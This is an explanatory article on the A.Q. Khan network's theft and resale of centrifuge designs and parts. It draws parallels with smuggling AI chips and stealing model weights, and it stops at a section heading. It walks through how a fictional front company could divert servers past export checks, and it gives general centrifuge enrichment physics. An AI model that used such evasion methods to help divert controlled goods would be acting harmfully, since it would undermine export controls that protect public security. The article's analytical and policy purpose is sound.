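# The A.Q. Khan network and illicit trafficking in AI chips and model weights

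## Centrifuges, AI chips, model weights and the controls on them

From about 1987 to 2003, a network of suppliers, brokers and companies around the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan sold and shipped abroad parts for gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Since 2022, smugglers have moved servers containing restricted AI chips to China, often using the same methods as the Khan network. They buy through an intermediary that hides the real customer and ship through a port in a third country. A trained AI model produced on those servers is a file, so a thief can copy it without shipping anything.

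Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004 to selling nuclear secrets. *The A. Q. Khan network* (Breivik and Toft, 2007), a study for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, calls him the starting point of a global network that could supply most of what an enrichment programme needs. Iran and Libya have admitted dealing with the network. North Korea denies buying enrichment technology, although Khan named it as a customer.

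### How a centrifuge enriches uranium

Mined uranium is almost entirely the isotope uranium-238. Only about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, and weapons-grade uranium usually has about 90 per cent. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so enrichment has to exploit the small difference in their weight.

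Plant operators first convert the uranium into uranium hexafluoride (UF6), a compound that turns to gas with gentle heating. A UF6 molecule has a mass of 349 units with uranium-235 and 352 with uranium-238, a difference of less than 1 per cent. The gas goes into a rotor, a thin tube that spins in a vacuum at tens of thousands of revolutions a minute. The spin pushes the heavier molecules a little harder towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. A slow circulation of gas along the tube strengthens the effect, and small pipes draw off two streams, one slightly enriched and one slightly depleted.

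A centrifuge separates better when its rotor spins faster, and how fast the rotor can spin depends on how strong its material is for its weight. Pakistan built two types from European designs, the P-1 with aluminium rotors and the P-2 with stronger steel rotors. Each machine also needs bearings, a motor and a power supply with an unusual frequency. Export officials call many of these parts, and the machine tools that make them, dual-use goods because they also have ordinary industrial uses.

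A single pass through a centrifuge enriches uranium only slightly. If one stage multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by a factor α, then *n* stages in a row multiply it by αⁿ. Going from natural uranium to 4 per cent reactor fuel means raising that ratio nearly sixfold. This takes ten stages if α is 1.2, the upper end of the usual range for centrifuges, and about 36 if α is 1.05. Gaseous diffusion, the older method that pressed UF6 through porous membranes, had a factor of 1.0043 and would need roughly 400 stages.

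A plant with ten stages still needs thousands of machines, because the gas inside a rotor is very thin and one centrifuge processes only a tiny amount of uranium in a year. Engineers therefore put many machines side by side in each stage and connect the stages in a cascade, in which the enriched stream goes to the next stage and the depleted stream goes back to the one before. A government that wants such a plant must obtain thousands of near-identical precision parts, and orders of that size are hard to hide unless the buyer splits them up or lies about their purpose.

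A false claim of civilian use is easy to make, because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. The rotor's design does not limit the level of enrichment. Most of the separation work also comes early, when there is the most uranium-238 to remove, so a plant that makes reactor fuel has already done most of the work needed to make bomb material.

A nuclear bomb needs either enriched uranium or plutonium, which forms in reactors, and getting the material is the main obstacle. Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, a paper for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, think it possible that a group without a state behind it could build a crude device from public information. They write that access to nuclear material is therefore generally considered the main bottleneck for such a group. Governments can try to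 make the material themselves, but few have had the industry to do it. According to Breivik and Toft, Pakistan did not, and had to import materials, components and technology. A working plant also takes more than drawings and parts, because technicians need tacit knowledge, the skill that comes from doing the work and that manuals fail to convey.

### Chips, servers and weights

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of multiplications and additions at once. These operations make up most of the computation in training and running an AI model. The best-known example in the smuggling cases is the H100, designed by the American company Nvidia. Chips of this class usually ship in servers, metal cabinets in which eight chips share memory, fast connections and cooling. Nvidia's own eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms and draws up to ten kilowatts. Data centres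 link hundreds or thousands of such servers to train a large model.

US rules compare chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. Using TPP lets officials set one threshold for chips of different designs, but it also lets a manufacturer design a chip that falls just below that threshold.

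All this machinery produces a set of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. They start out more or less random. The developer's software feeds in text or other data, measures how far the model's output is from the desired one, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this across trillions of words. The trained weights hold what the model has learned, and anyone with them and fairly standard software can run the model.

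Model weights are expensive to make. A leading developer keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks or months on one training run, and also pays for failed experiments, data and staff. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing, since even the largest sets fit on a few ordinary storage drives. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and one eight-chip server is enough for many large models. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

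Whoever stole centrifuge drawings from Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment consortium, still had to build factories and learn to run the machines. Stolen model weights are the finished result of training. The theft also leaves the original in place, so an inventory will not reveal it.

### How an export control works

Export controls begin with a list of goods. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules for dual-use goods. BIS defines an "item" as a commodity, software or technology, so the controls can cover a drawing or a file as well as a machine. In January 2025 it added the weights of certain advanced AI models to the list. Four months later it announced that it would not enforce the rule that created the entry, and in November 2026 it removed the entry, according to National Law Review (2026).

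If an item is not on the control list, officials may have little more than persuasion to stop its export. Before governments tightened their rules, two Dutch companies delivered 6,200 unfinished steel rotor tubes to Pakistan. According to Breivik and Toft, the Dutch authorities had asked them not to but had no specific export ban to invoke, and the order was too large for the companies to turn down. One answer is "catch-all" rules, which require a licence even for unlisted goods if the exporter knows they will serve, for example, a weapons programme.

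A licence is a government's permission for a particular export. Whether an exporter needs one depends on the item, the destination, the end user (whoever finally receives and uses the goods) and the intended use. BIS also keeps an Entity List of organisations that may receive controlled goods only under licence. An exporter who needs a licence may still get one. Officials review some applications with a presumption of refusal and others case by case. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review.

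An exporter learns about the end user mostly from the customer, so the exporter's state of mind is central to the law. Under BIS's definition, "knowledge" of a fact includes awareness that it is highly probable. Investigators may infer that awareness if the exporter disregards facts it knows or deliberately avoids learning more. A company that tells its sales staff not to ask where the goods are going therefore cannot use ignorance as a defence.

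*Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, BIS's standing advice on knowing one's customer, however, does not require exporters to "go behind" a customer's statements unless something looks wrong or another rule requires it. Its "red flags" include a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers, a buyer who declines routine installation, and a freight forwarder named as the final destination. An exporter who sees a red flag must inquire, and should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS if there is no good explanation.

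US export controls can still apply after goods reach a foreign country. BIS defines a re-export as a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another, and warns companies that re-exporting an American-made item may require a US licence. A change of end user or end use within one country can also require permission. But the officials at foreign ports work for other governments, which may have different laws and priorities.

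### An order with a false end user

Suppose a fictional company, Meridian Cloud, orders 32 servers containing 256 chips from an American manufacturer. Meridian's registered office is in a country to which such servers can be exported without a licence. A firm in a second country is providing the money. Exporting the same servers there would require a licence, which the firm expects BIS to refuse.

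Meridian is a front company that buys in its own name for a hidden customer. It signs a certificate that names itself as the end user, gives the address of a local data centre and promises not to re-export. The manufacturer checks the names against the Entity List, finds no match, and looks at the business licence, which is genuine. Seeing no red flags, it ships the order.

The servers first arrive at the destination listed in the paperwork. A freight forwarder then unpacks them, relabels them as ordinary computer parts and sends them to the firm that paid for them. This second shipment is a re-export and needs a licence, but the only party able to apply for one is the party hiding the shipment. Sending goods through a third country is called transshipment, and it is legal and routine in most trade. It becomes diversion when the goods go to a buyer or country that is not permitted to have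 them. An inspector who visits the data centre months later for an end-use check may find the racks empty and the company unreachable.

Smugglers get past the seller's check by naming a false end user and past the border check by shipping through a third country, since customs officers on the first leg see a permitted destination. Up to that point, every document can be accurate except for the line naming the end user.

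A more suspicious seller might have caught it. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) advises sellers to check whether a customer was founded after October 2022, when the first of these chip controls began, and whether it has much of an online presence. It also recommends asking the data centre to confirm that it has the power, cooling and space for the servers. Meridian's 32 machines would draw around 320 kilowatts, which a rented office could not supply. But a data centre's confirmation can be false, so BIS also recommends site visits or independent audits, which add time and expense to honest sales too.

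If exports to the third country required a licence, Meridian would have to make the same false statement to a licensing officer, who can consult intelligence that no manufacturer has. The United States introduced such a requirement in November 2026 for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where, National Law Review reports, it sees an elevated risk of diversion. However, the hidden customer could leave the servers in the data centre and rent their computing power over a network, so there would be no second shipment to stop.

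Meridian's order would work in much the same way if it were for steel tubes instead of servers. The main difference is what the seller can reasonably believe. Steel tubes have many innocent uses, and their maker may never have heard of a gas centrifuge. But the manufacturer of an AI server knows what the machine does, and can be deceived only about who will use it and where.

### Why AI policy uses the nuclear comparison

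The comparison has some basis in law. BIS justifies the chip controls partly by the use of advanced chips in designing and testing weapons, including nuclear weapons. It also applies the catch-all rules on weapons of mass destruction to chips that train AI models for such purposes. The broader argument is that powerful AI may be dangerous in the wrong hands, so governments should control what is needed to build it as they control what is needed to build nuclear weapons.

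Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made that argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect great powers to deter one another, because a state that tries to seize a decisive lead in AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. For terrorists and other rogue actors, whom threats may not restrain, they propose nonproliferation.

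For chips they propose "compute security", modeled on controls over fissile material and chemical weapons precursors. States should know reliably where high-end AI chips are and stop smugglers from delivering them to rogue actors. They suggest monitoring shipments, tracking inventories and building security features into the chips, such as geolocation to check a chip's location after delivery. For weights they propose "information security", comparable to the protection of other sensitive information, to keep the most advanced models from being leaked or stolen. They also propose that AI companies detect and block malicious use of their models, using safeguards they liken to the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

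Comparing AI chips with fissile material is useful, but the two differ in how long they last and in how much of each matters. A bomb consumes its uranium, whereas a chip, like a centrifuge, keeps working for years. Tracking chips is therefore more worthwhile, because a diverted chip is still worth finding long after it has left the port. International rules place as little as 2 kilograms of plutonium in the strictest category of protection, as Lackner and Kara note, while a single missing server would hardly help anyone train a leading model.

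Hendrycks and his co-authors base their case for nonproliferation on an interest all nations share, keeping dangerous capabilities from terrorists. But Khan's known customers were governments, and the chip smuggling that most concerns Washington supplies China, one of the great powers in the deterrence half of the plan. Beijing has no obvious reason to help the United States keep American chips out of China, even if both would like to keep them from terrorists.

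For a terrorist group, model weights probably matter more than chips. Such a group could not plausibly assemble the thousands of chips needed to train a leading model, but it would not need to if it could copy the finished weights and run them on one rented server.

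## 1972–1986: how Pakistan copied a European design and bought the parts

Khan came from Bhopal, in British India, and moved to Pakistan with his family in 1952. He went to Europe to study in 1961, and by 1972 he had a doctorate in metallurgical engineering from Leuven in Belgium. That May he started work at FDO, an Amsterdam engineering laboratory with contracts from Ultra Centrifuge Nederland (UCN), the Dutch partner in Urenco.

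Khan first visited UCN's enrichment plant at Almelo in his first week on the job, according to *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005). He had no clearance for the plant, but he went back many times with his employers' consent. Dutch intelligence officers soon began to watch him because he kept asking technical questions unrelated to his own projects.

Corera argues in *The nuclear shopping-mall* that Khan became a spy only after he reached Europe, shaken by Pakistan's defeat in the 1971 war with India. India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and in September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, offering to help. Late that year, UCN asked him to translate into Dutch documents on the G-1 and G-2, two advanced German centrifuges that were the best designs UCN's partners had. He had the documents to himself for 16 days.

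Khan probably learned much more than those documents contained. According to Kernenergie in Nederland (2005), which cites a radio broadcast, a secret Dutch report of July 1979 concluded that he had been able to gather everything FDO knew about centrifuges. FDO had developed manufacturing techniques for UCN's machines, probably including a newer model called the 4M.

Khan left for Pakistan on 15 December 1975. According to Laufer, he took copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials. The Dutch economics minister, Laurens Jan Brinkhorst, said in a January 2006 debate in the lower house of parliament that Khan had probably taken no blueprints, only contacts and knowledge of Urenco's suppliers. But Corera reports that a British inspector who had worked for Urenco in the early 1970s saw Iran's centrifuges decades later and found them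 identical, to the millimetre, to the models he remembered. That is hard to reconcile with Brinkhorst's account.

The list of suppliers may have mattered as much as the drawings. In a debate printed in Hansard (1979), Tam Dalyell, a Labour MP who pursued the affair in the House of Commons, argued that knowing where to buy parts was possibly the most important thing Khan had learned, because Pakistan could not make some of them itself.

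### The colleague who reported him

Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, later told Dutch investigators that in mid-1975 Khan had asked him to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. In 2021 government lawyers reviewed the surviving records to determine whether the state had wronged Veerman. The Ministerie van BZK's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), a memo to the Dutch interior minister, reports what they could establish.

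In 1975 Veerman made two anonymous calls to a director's secretary at FDO's parent company to report his suspicions of a foreign colleague. The lawyers could not determine whether he named Khan. In 1976 he raised the matter with his supervisor during a car journey, but only in general terms, because he knew the supervisor was on good terms with Khan. The parent company's directors invited him to a meeting in September 1976, nine months after Khan had gone. He gave a detailed account at the meeting, which an officer of the BVD, the Dutch security service, also attended.

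The next year Khan wrote from Pakistan and asked Veerman to photograph material that was a state secret. Veerman showed the letter to FDO's management. In 1979 he told BVD officers that a director had said the letter would be dangerous for the company if the police got hold of it, and had suggested burning it. Veerman kept it. In October 1977 FDO applied for permission to dismiss him, citing a lack of work, and he lost his job the following July. The national ombudsman decided in 1986 that the dismissal was not directly connected to what Veerman had told the BVD. But in 2020 the Dutch whistleblowers' authority found it plausible that he had lost his job because of his warnings, and recognised him as a whistleblower.

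Dirk van Delft, who wrote a book on the case, doubts that taking Veerman seriously would have been enough to stop Khan, but thinks better intelligence work might have. The authorities had their own suspicions. In 1975 a security official at the economics ministry had Khan taken off centrifuge work, as the justice minister, Piet Hein Donner, told the Tweede Kamer. A limited inquiry then found no grounds for further action. By then Khan had already spent his 16 days with the German documents, and he stayed at FDO for about two more months.

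### A conviction that did not last

Dutch prosecutors needed hard evidence of a crime, Donner said, and it began to emerge only in 1979, when Pakistan's enrichment project became known. In November 1983 a Dutch court convicted Khan of espionage in his absence and sentenced him to four years in prison. An appeal court overturned the verdict in 1985 because he had not received a proper summons.

Donner said the appeal judges had not addressed the substance of the case. Prosecutors still saw no point in a second trial, since Pakistan would not extradite Khan and they did not know exactly where to send a new summons. Krista van Velzen, an opposition MP, objected that Khan had since returned to the Netherlands several times, in some cases with official permission. The criminal file has disappeared. Archive inspectors concluded in 2005 that officials had probably destroyed it under the ordinary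 rules, but could not rule out that someone had borrowed it and never returned it.

American intelligence may also have protected Khan. Laufer writes that US officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him so they could keep watching him, and Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, has also spoken of American interference. Donner said the files held no sign of it. But he also told parliament that his ministry does not record the involvement of foreign services, so the absence of records is weak evidence either way.

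### Buying a plant in pieces

Pakistan was already seeking centrifuge parts before Khan left the Netherlands. In August 1975 S.A. Butt, a physicist at the Pakistani embassy in Belgium, approached a Dutch company for high-frequency inverters, which supply and control centrifuge motors. When Khan arrived in Pakistan, he joined its Atomic Energy Commission but soon quarrelled with it. In July 1976 Bhutto gave him his own organisation, the Engineering Research Laboratory, to build the enrichment plant at Kahuta. The laboratory took Khan's name in 1981 and became known as KRL. In a 2005 thesis summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Christopher Clary argues that Khan's later export business grew out of part of this buying operation.

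The buyers began with the list of suppliers. Khan knew which firms already made each part for Urenco, so his buyers could go to a company that had the right machines and was used to the tolerances. They then needed to order under a name that would not attract attention. Embassy staff placed some orders themselves, sometimes with firms outside the country where they were posted. Pakistan's embassy in Bonn, for example, bought steel tubes from a Dutch firm. The buyers placed other orders through front companies. Philips sold spare parts for cryogenerators, machines that make liquid air or nitrogen, to a chemical company in Islamabad and assumed that this company would use them. Brinkhorst told parliament that the question of whether the company was a front had come up only much later.

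The buyers bought parts separately because ordering a complete centrifuge would have revealed its purpose. A P-2 centrifuge has around 100 parts, many of which look harmless on their own. A company making the tubes had no reason to know that someone else had ordered inverters. Splitting the purchase also meant that most of the items were not on the control lists, which concentrated on equipment made specially for nuclear use.

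If one government objected, the buyers could try another firm or another country. They sought inverters in the Netherlands in 1975 and apparently got some later in Britain. Each government had its own list of controlled goods and mainly saw the orders placed with its own companies.

Few of the suppliers needed much persuading. Corera describes the network as mainly European businessmen who were happy to take the profits. Albright and Hinderstein's *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* (2005) names the German vacuum-equipment company Leybold Heraeus and its sister firms as major suppliers to several secret nuclear programmes, including Pakistan's, before the group reformed itself in the early 1990s. Some suppliers also had political reasons for helping. Henk Slebos, a Dutch businessman and close friend of Khan, said on television in 2005 that he had helped because he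 agreed in principle with Pakistan having a bomb.

Khan's old employer, FDO, also became a supplier. A lawyer who had defended the firm recalled that investigators had looked into parts it sent to Pakistan at Khan's request, while he was supposedly there on holiday. The Dutch campaign group Stop Wapenhandel has published the official papers on the affair and lists a summary of FDO's deals with Pakistan among them.

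Expertise was harder to control than hardware. American diplomats asked Dutch officials about engineers who knowingly advised on a sensitive nuclear plant. According to a secret cable from the US Embassy in The Hague, the officials said they could stop such consulting only if it involved classified technology or a firm connected with the Dutch centrifuge programme, and that it was otherwise legal.

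### The tubes and the inverters

The best-documented purchase is of the 6,200 Dutch steel tubes, which Van Doorne Transmissie supplied in 1976 without an export licence. A law student in Tilburg worked out the firm's name and published it in his university newspaper, and the US Embassy in The Hague passed it to Washington in *The Khan Affair* (September 1980). *The Khan Affair* calls the tubes centrifuge casings, whereas Breivik and Toft describe them as unfinished rotors.

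Steel tubing generally needed no licence, but the Dutch authorities expected traders to recognise when their goods might have a nuclear use and to apply for one. An economics ministry official told the Americans that it would be difficult to prove the firm had knowingly shipped the tubes for nuclear purposes, partly because much of the case was already years old. Van Doorne's manager said that the company had done everything openly and had realised it needed a licence only in September 1979, when customs officers at Schiphol airport sent back about 300 tubes. But the ministry said it had objected both orally and in writing, so he almost certainly knew of its objections. The ministry's warnings did not stop the exports, which ended, according to a company spokesman, after customs officers found that a shipping document did not match the contents of the crates.

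The inverter purchase is less well documented. Dalyell told the Commons on 18 December 1979 that Weargate Ltd, an alleged dummy company in Swansea, had reportedly bought inverters from Emerson Electric Controls in Swindon and sent them to Pakistan. He had shown his material to the Department of Energy in advance, but he gave no date for the sale and put the matter to the government as a question, so it remains an MP's allegation.

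If he was right, the purchase got round the law in two ways. Emerson was selling to a customer in Britain, so Weargate was the exporter and had any duty to apply for a licence. Britain also appears to have had no export control on inverters at the time. Dalyell asked when ministers had introduced one, and argued that they would have done so much earlier if the Dutch had told them about Khan.

### From drawings to enriched uranium

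Khan's laboratory had working P-1 prototypes in 1978, and Laufer dates Pakistan's first enrichment of uranium to 4 April that year, less than two years and four months after Khan left the Netherlands. Pakistan took much longer to produce enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon. Laufer dates that to the mid-1980s, about ten years after the theft.

The programme took ten years, which is long given that it started with proven designs, a list of suppliers and a prime minister's backing. Pakistan's technicians spent much of that time on work they had to do themselves, even with the drawings. The slow progress also gave foreign governments several years to interfere after they learned of the plant in 1979.

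### Why governments that knew did not stop it

The Dutch had the earliest warning but did not share it. Dalyell complained that people in the Netherlands had known of the breach for four years before Britain and West Germany, the other partners in Urenco, heard of it. He suspected embarrassment, since nuclear policy could bring down a Dutch government, but admitted he was guessing. Sharing the warning might have helped, because officials who knew what Khan had taken would have had reason to ask why Pakistan wanted inverters.

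Secrecy also delayed a full public account in the Netherlands. The Bos working group's *Investigative report Kahn-affair* (1979), an inquiry by several Dutch ministries, reached parliament in 1980 only in an adapted version, and the ministries did not publish the original until December 2005. Brinkhorst defended the delay by saying that the details of suppliers and components would have given other countries a kind of shopping list.

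Even a determined government had limited powers. Dutch inspectors checked Urenco's suppliers in 1979 and found one company and one person who might have delivered sensitive goods to Pakistan. Prosecutors took both to court and won one conviction. Some countries adopted catch-all rules for unlisted parts on their own. Albright and Hinderstein note that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting states coordinate their controls, did not agree until May 2004 that all its members should have such rules. The Dutch also could not have shut down Kahuta's supply alone, since, as Brinkhorst pointed out, Khan had drawn on Britain and the United States too.

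The United States had far more influence over Pakistan, and for a few months it used that influence. In April 1979 it cut off economic and military aid after its intelligence services learned of the Kahuta plant. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Pakistan, which shared a long border with Afghanistan, became the main route for American weapons to the Afghan resistance. Laufer writes that Pakistan's new strategic importance ensured that no meaningful sanctions would follow, and that this policy became firmer after Ronald Reagan won the presidency in 1980. Albright and Hinderstein argue that in both the 1980s and the 1990s the United States too often put other priorities ahead of exposing Khan and putting him out of business.

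American officials could see this as a trade in which Pakistan got a bomb and the United States kept an ally against the Soviet army. But that view depended on the centrifuge parts staying in Pakistan. In the mid-1980s Khan reportedly began to order twice as many components as the Pakistani programme needed. Western intelligence services still thought he was buying only for Pakistan and apparently missed the change. By 1987 he had a buyer in Iran.

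## 1987–2002: sales to Iran and North Korea, and whether the Pakistani state consented

By the mid-1980s Khan's laboratory, KRL, had more P-1 centrifuges than it needed. It was moving to the P-2, which spins about twice as fast and enriches uranium more than twice as efficiently. According to *Nuclear black markets* (2007), a dossier from the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), Khan and his foreign partners could make more money by selling the surplus machines and parts to other countries. The IISS could not establish whether all the extra parts Khan ordered reached Pakistan or some went to Dubai for storage or resale.

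His suppliers had their own reason to seek customers, because a finished Pakistani plant would need fewer parts. In 1989 Gotthard Lerch, a German engineer who had long supplied Khan, tried to sell centrifuge designs to South Africa. The apartheid government thought the price too high, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2010). From 1987, KRL's scientists also made its skills known by publishing papers on centrifuges made of maraging steel, an exceptionally strong alloy. Laufer notes that the papers included information that American and European governments would normally classify.

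Khan could sell the surplus because almost nobody had the authority to ask where it went. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto had run the weapons programme personally, with a small office that solved the laboratories' problems but did not regulate them. General Zia ul-Haq, who overthrew him in 1977, feared foreign spies and ordered more secrecy. He also encouraged KRL's rivalry with the Atomic Energy Commission, which gave Khan a reason to hide his work from other Pakistani officials. Only the president could question KRL's imports or exports, according to the IISS, and nobody checked Khan's foreign travel for more than two decades.

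KRL's guards, whose job was to keep foreign spies out, reported to Khan. Most were army officers who had retired or were about to, and they could expect financial benefits as long as he valued them. Everyone in the programme also knew that buying parts abroad meant getting round other countries' rules, so an official who noticed an odd shipment had little reason to think it improper. Shi-chin Lin, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, quotes an aide to a later Pakistani president as saying Khan had "a complete blank check".

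### Iran's first purchase

Iran first tried to buy nuclear technology openly. It later explained its change of course to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council resolutions* (2007), foreign contracts worth about $10 billion went unfulfilled after the 1979 revolution. Iran sought reactors from several countries in the mid-1980s without success, then decided to buy enrichment technology on the black market. On 28 February 1987 the head of its Atomic Energy Organization wrote to the prime minister that the work should be "treated fully confidentially", and the prime minister endorsed the plan five days later.

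Iran also asked the Pakistani government for help. Zia agreed to civil nuclear cooperation, which included training for at least six Iranians, but his aides say he told his nuclear managers to "play around" with the Iranians and give them nothing substantial. Iranian intelligence agents then apparently looked for another way to get help. It is unclear whether they approached Khan's associates or the associates approached them.

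The two sides met in Dubai in 1987. The sellers reportedly included S. Mohamed Farouq, an Indian-born businessman whose computer company had supplied Khan, and his Sri Lankan nephew, Buhary Syed Abu Tahir. Heinz Mebus, a German engineer and old friend of Khan, reportedly attended some of the meetings. The sellers presented a one-page handwritten offer that listed a disassembled sample centrifuge with drawings, plans for a complete plant, materials for 2,000 machines, and vacuum and electrical equipment. It also mentioned equipment for turning UF6 back into uranium metal and casting it. Prices reportedly ranged from millions to hundreds of millions of dollars.

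Iran paid about $3 million for what Corera describes as a set of designs. Iran told inspectors that it also received some components of two disassembled centrifuges. In 2007 the IAEA concluded that Iran's account of this purchase was consistent with the agency's other information, including interviews with members of the network. Laufer's chronology, compiled in 2005, mentions a much larger deal to help build a cascade of 50,000 machines, but the papers that Iran showed inspectors later that year include a layout for a plant of 2,000. Iran bought other items on the list directly from manufacturers, using supplier information that Khan had also provided.

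One 15-page document explains how to turn UF6 into uranium metal and cast it into hemispheres, work that the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, described as related to making nuclear weapons components. Iran says that the network included the document without being asked. The IISS finds this claim inconsistent with what is known about the exchange of price lists, although the sellers wrote the offer and could have added casting equipment on their own initiative. By November 2007, the IAEA had seen no sign that Iran had converted UF6 to metal and cast it.

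Iran also said that its Atomic Energy Organization was the only institution involved in the decision or the programme. According to the IISS, Mohammad Eslami was reportedly a key participant in the 1987 meetings. He represented an Iranian military front company and later became a Revolutionary Guard commander. If that is right, Iran's denial of any military involvement is false.

### Failure, and a second deal

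Iran could not build reliable centrifuges from the drawings. It said that it assigned only three researchers to the work between 1987 and 1993, and that the network did not help them with their technical problems. The IAEA found these statements "not inconsistent" with its evidence, a weaker endorsement than it gave to Iran's account of the 1987 purchase.

In 1993 Iran and the network agreed on a larger deal, for P-1 drawings and the parts for 500 machines. Iran says that Tahir approached an Iranian company, but members of the network gave a different account of how the deal began, and inspectors could not confirm which side had initiated it. According to the IISS, Iran made an initial payment of $3 million and began shipping the goods on its own merchant vessels in early 1994. The total price is unknown. The IAEA concluded that Libya had originally ordered most of these items and that the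 network delivered them to Iran between 1994 and 1996.

The parts were of poor quality. Pakistan had already used some of them in its own enrichment work, and Iranian technicians reportedly damaged some of the old machines while unpacking and assembling them. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005) records Iran's statement that it held up to ten meetings with the middlemen between 1996 and 1999, all about bad components and technical questions. The IISS counts 13 meetings from 1994 to 1999.

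The network handed over a full set of P-2 drawings as compensation at a meeting in Dubai in 1996, as both Iran and key members of the network told the IAEA in 2007. A few months earlier, the IISS had written that the drawings were part of the 1993 offer, but the IAEA's later account is supported by testimony from both sides. That account also casts doubt on Iran's 2005 statement that it had never discussed the P-2 design at the meetings of 1996 to 1999.

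Tahir told inspectors in 2006 that the network had sent Iran three complete P-2 centrifuges in 1997 as models to copy, but he offered no documents to support this, and Iran denies receiving them. In November 2007 the IAEA reported that it had no credible procurement information showing that Iran had acquired P-2 centrifuges or components in this period.

The used parts eventually exposed the purchase. In 2003 Iran told the IAEA it had made its centrifuges itself. Inspectors then found particles of highly enriched uranium on the equipment, and Iran admitted the centrifuges had come from abroad. Despite their defects, the parts and drawings let Iran skip many research steps. Iran says it successfully tested P-1 machines at the end of the 1990s, more than ten years after its first payment in Dubai.

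### An offer to Iraq

In October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, an intermediary for Khan offered Iraqi intelligence officers a bomb design and help with enrichment. He asked for $5 million in advance and a 10 per cent commission on all purchases, and said that a company Khan owned in Dubai would handle goods from Western Europe. In 1995, UN inspectors found a memo about the offer among papers at a chicken farm owned by Saddam Hussein's son-in-law. The head of Iraq's nuclear programme had wanted to explore the offer but warned that it might be a Western trap, and the Gulf War soon made any deal impossible. Laufer describes the IAEA's investigation of the memo in the 1990s as inconclusive. By 2007, according to the IISS, the agency's officials were fully convinced that the offer was genuine and that Iraq had not asked for it.

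### Centrifuges for North Korea

Khan is not known to have used his foreign partners in his dealings with North Korea. The evidence for these dealings is much thinner than for his sales to Iran, because North Korea denies them and most of the details come from Pakistani officials.

General Pervez Musharraf, who took power in a 1999 coup, gave the fullest account in his 2006 autobiography. He wrote that Khan had transferred "nearly two dozen" P-1 and P-2 centrifuges, a gas flow meter, special oils, and coaching that included visits to secret centrifuge plants. A year earlier he had spoken of "probably a dozen" machines, and earlier reports had mentioned only P-1s. The IISS reports that Western governments put the number at about 20, without explaining how they reached it. According to an official who briefed journalists in 2004, Khan signed a 12-page confession to supplying old and discarded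 centrifuges, drawings and depleted UF6. The Americans could not check this with Khan himself and, Corera writes, had to send their questions through Pakistan's intelligence service, the ISI.

Laufer places the first transfers to North Korea around 1997 but calls that date highly uncertain. The Pakistani government says the transfers ended in 2001, but others believe they continued until 2003. The CIA concluded that North Korea began its centrifuge programme in 2000, partly because overhead images showed unmarked containers on Pakistani military transport aircraft, though the images could not show what the containers held.

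North Korea's later orders are better evidence, because they do not depend on the word of Khan or Musharraf. According to the IISS, it sought centrifuge materials in industrial quantities from 2000. In April 2003 French, German and Egyptian authorities stopped a ship in the Suez Canal carrying 22 tonnes of aluminium tubes that matched the specifications of Urenco's centrifuge casings. A German firm had sold them, supposedly for delivery to a Chinese aircraft company. The full order of 200 tonnes was enough for 3,500 to 4,000 centrifuges. The tubes show that North Korea was pursuing a Urenco-type machine on a large scale, but not who had given it the design. Khan's two dozen centrifuges would have been far too few to make useful quantities of bomb material, but North Korean engineers could have copied them.

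Pakistan badly wanted ballistic missiles to match those India was developing, but most European suppliers refused to sell it the technology. KRL was responsible for Pakistan's liquid-fuel missiles, and in November 1995 Pakistan apparently agreed to buy between 12 and 25 North Korean No-dong missiles, with a range of 1,000 to 1,500 kilometres. Pakistan was short of foreign currency, with reserves in 1996 that would have covered only three weeks of imports, and many analysts suspect that it paid partly in centrifuge technology. Hwang Jang Yop, a senior North Korean official who defected, said that the two countries agreed on such an exchange in the summer of 1996.

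Pakistani governments insist that they paid $210 million in cash for the missiles. That comes to between $8 million and $18 million per missile, although the sum also covered the transfer of technology. The IISS cites estimates of $1.5 million to $2 million for shorter-range North Korean missiles and $6 million for a longer-range one, so the stated price does not look too low to be the full payment. Pakistan could also have afforded it, since it imported $819 million worth of arms in 1995–96. But outsiders cannot verify that it paid this sum. There is also little public evidence that North Korea paid Khan or his associates for the centrifuges. If the Pakistani government had such evidence, it would have had good reason to publish it, because it would help to show that Khan had made a private sale.

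### Rogue official or state policy

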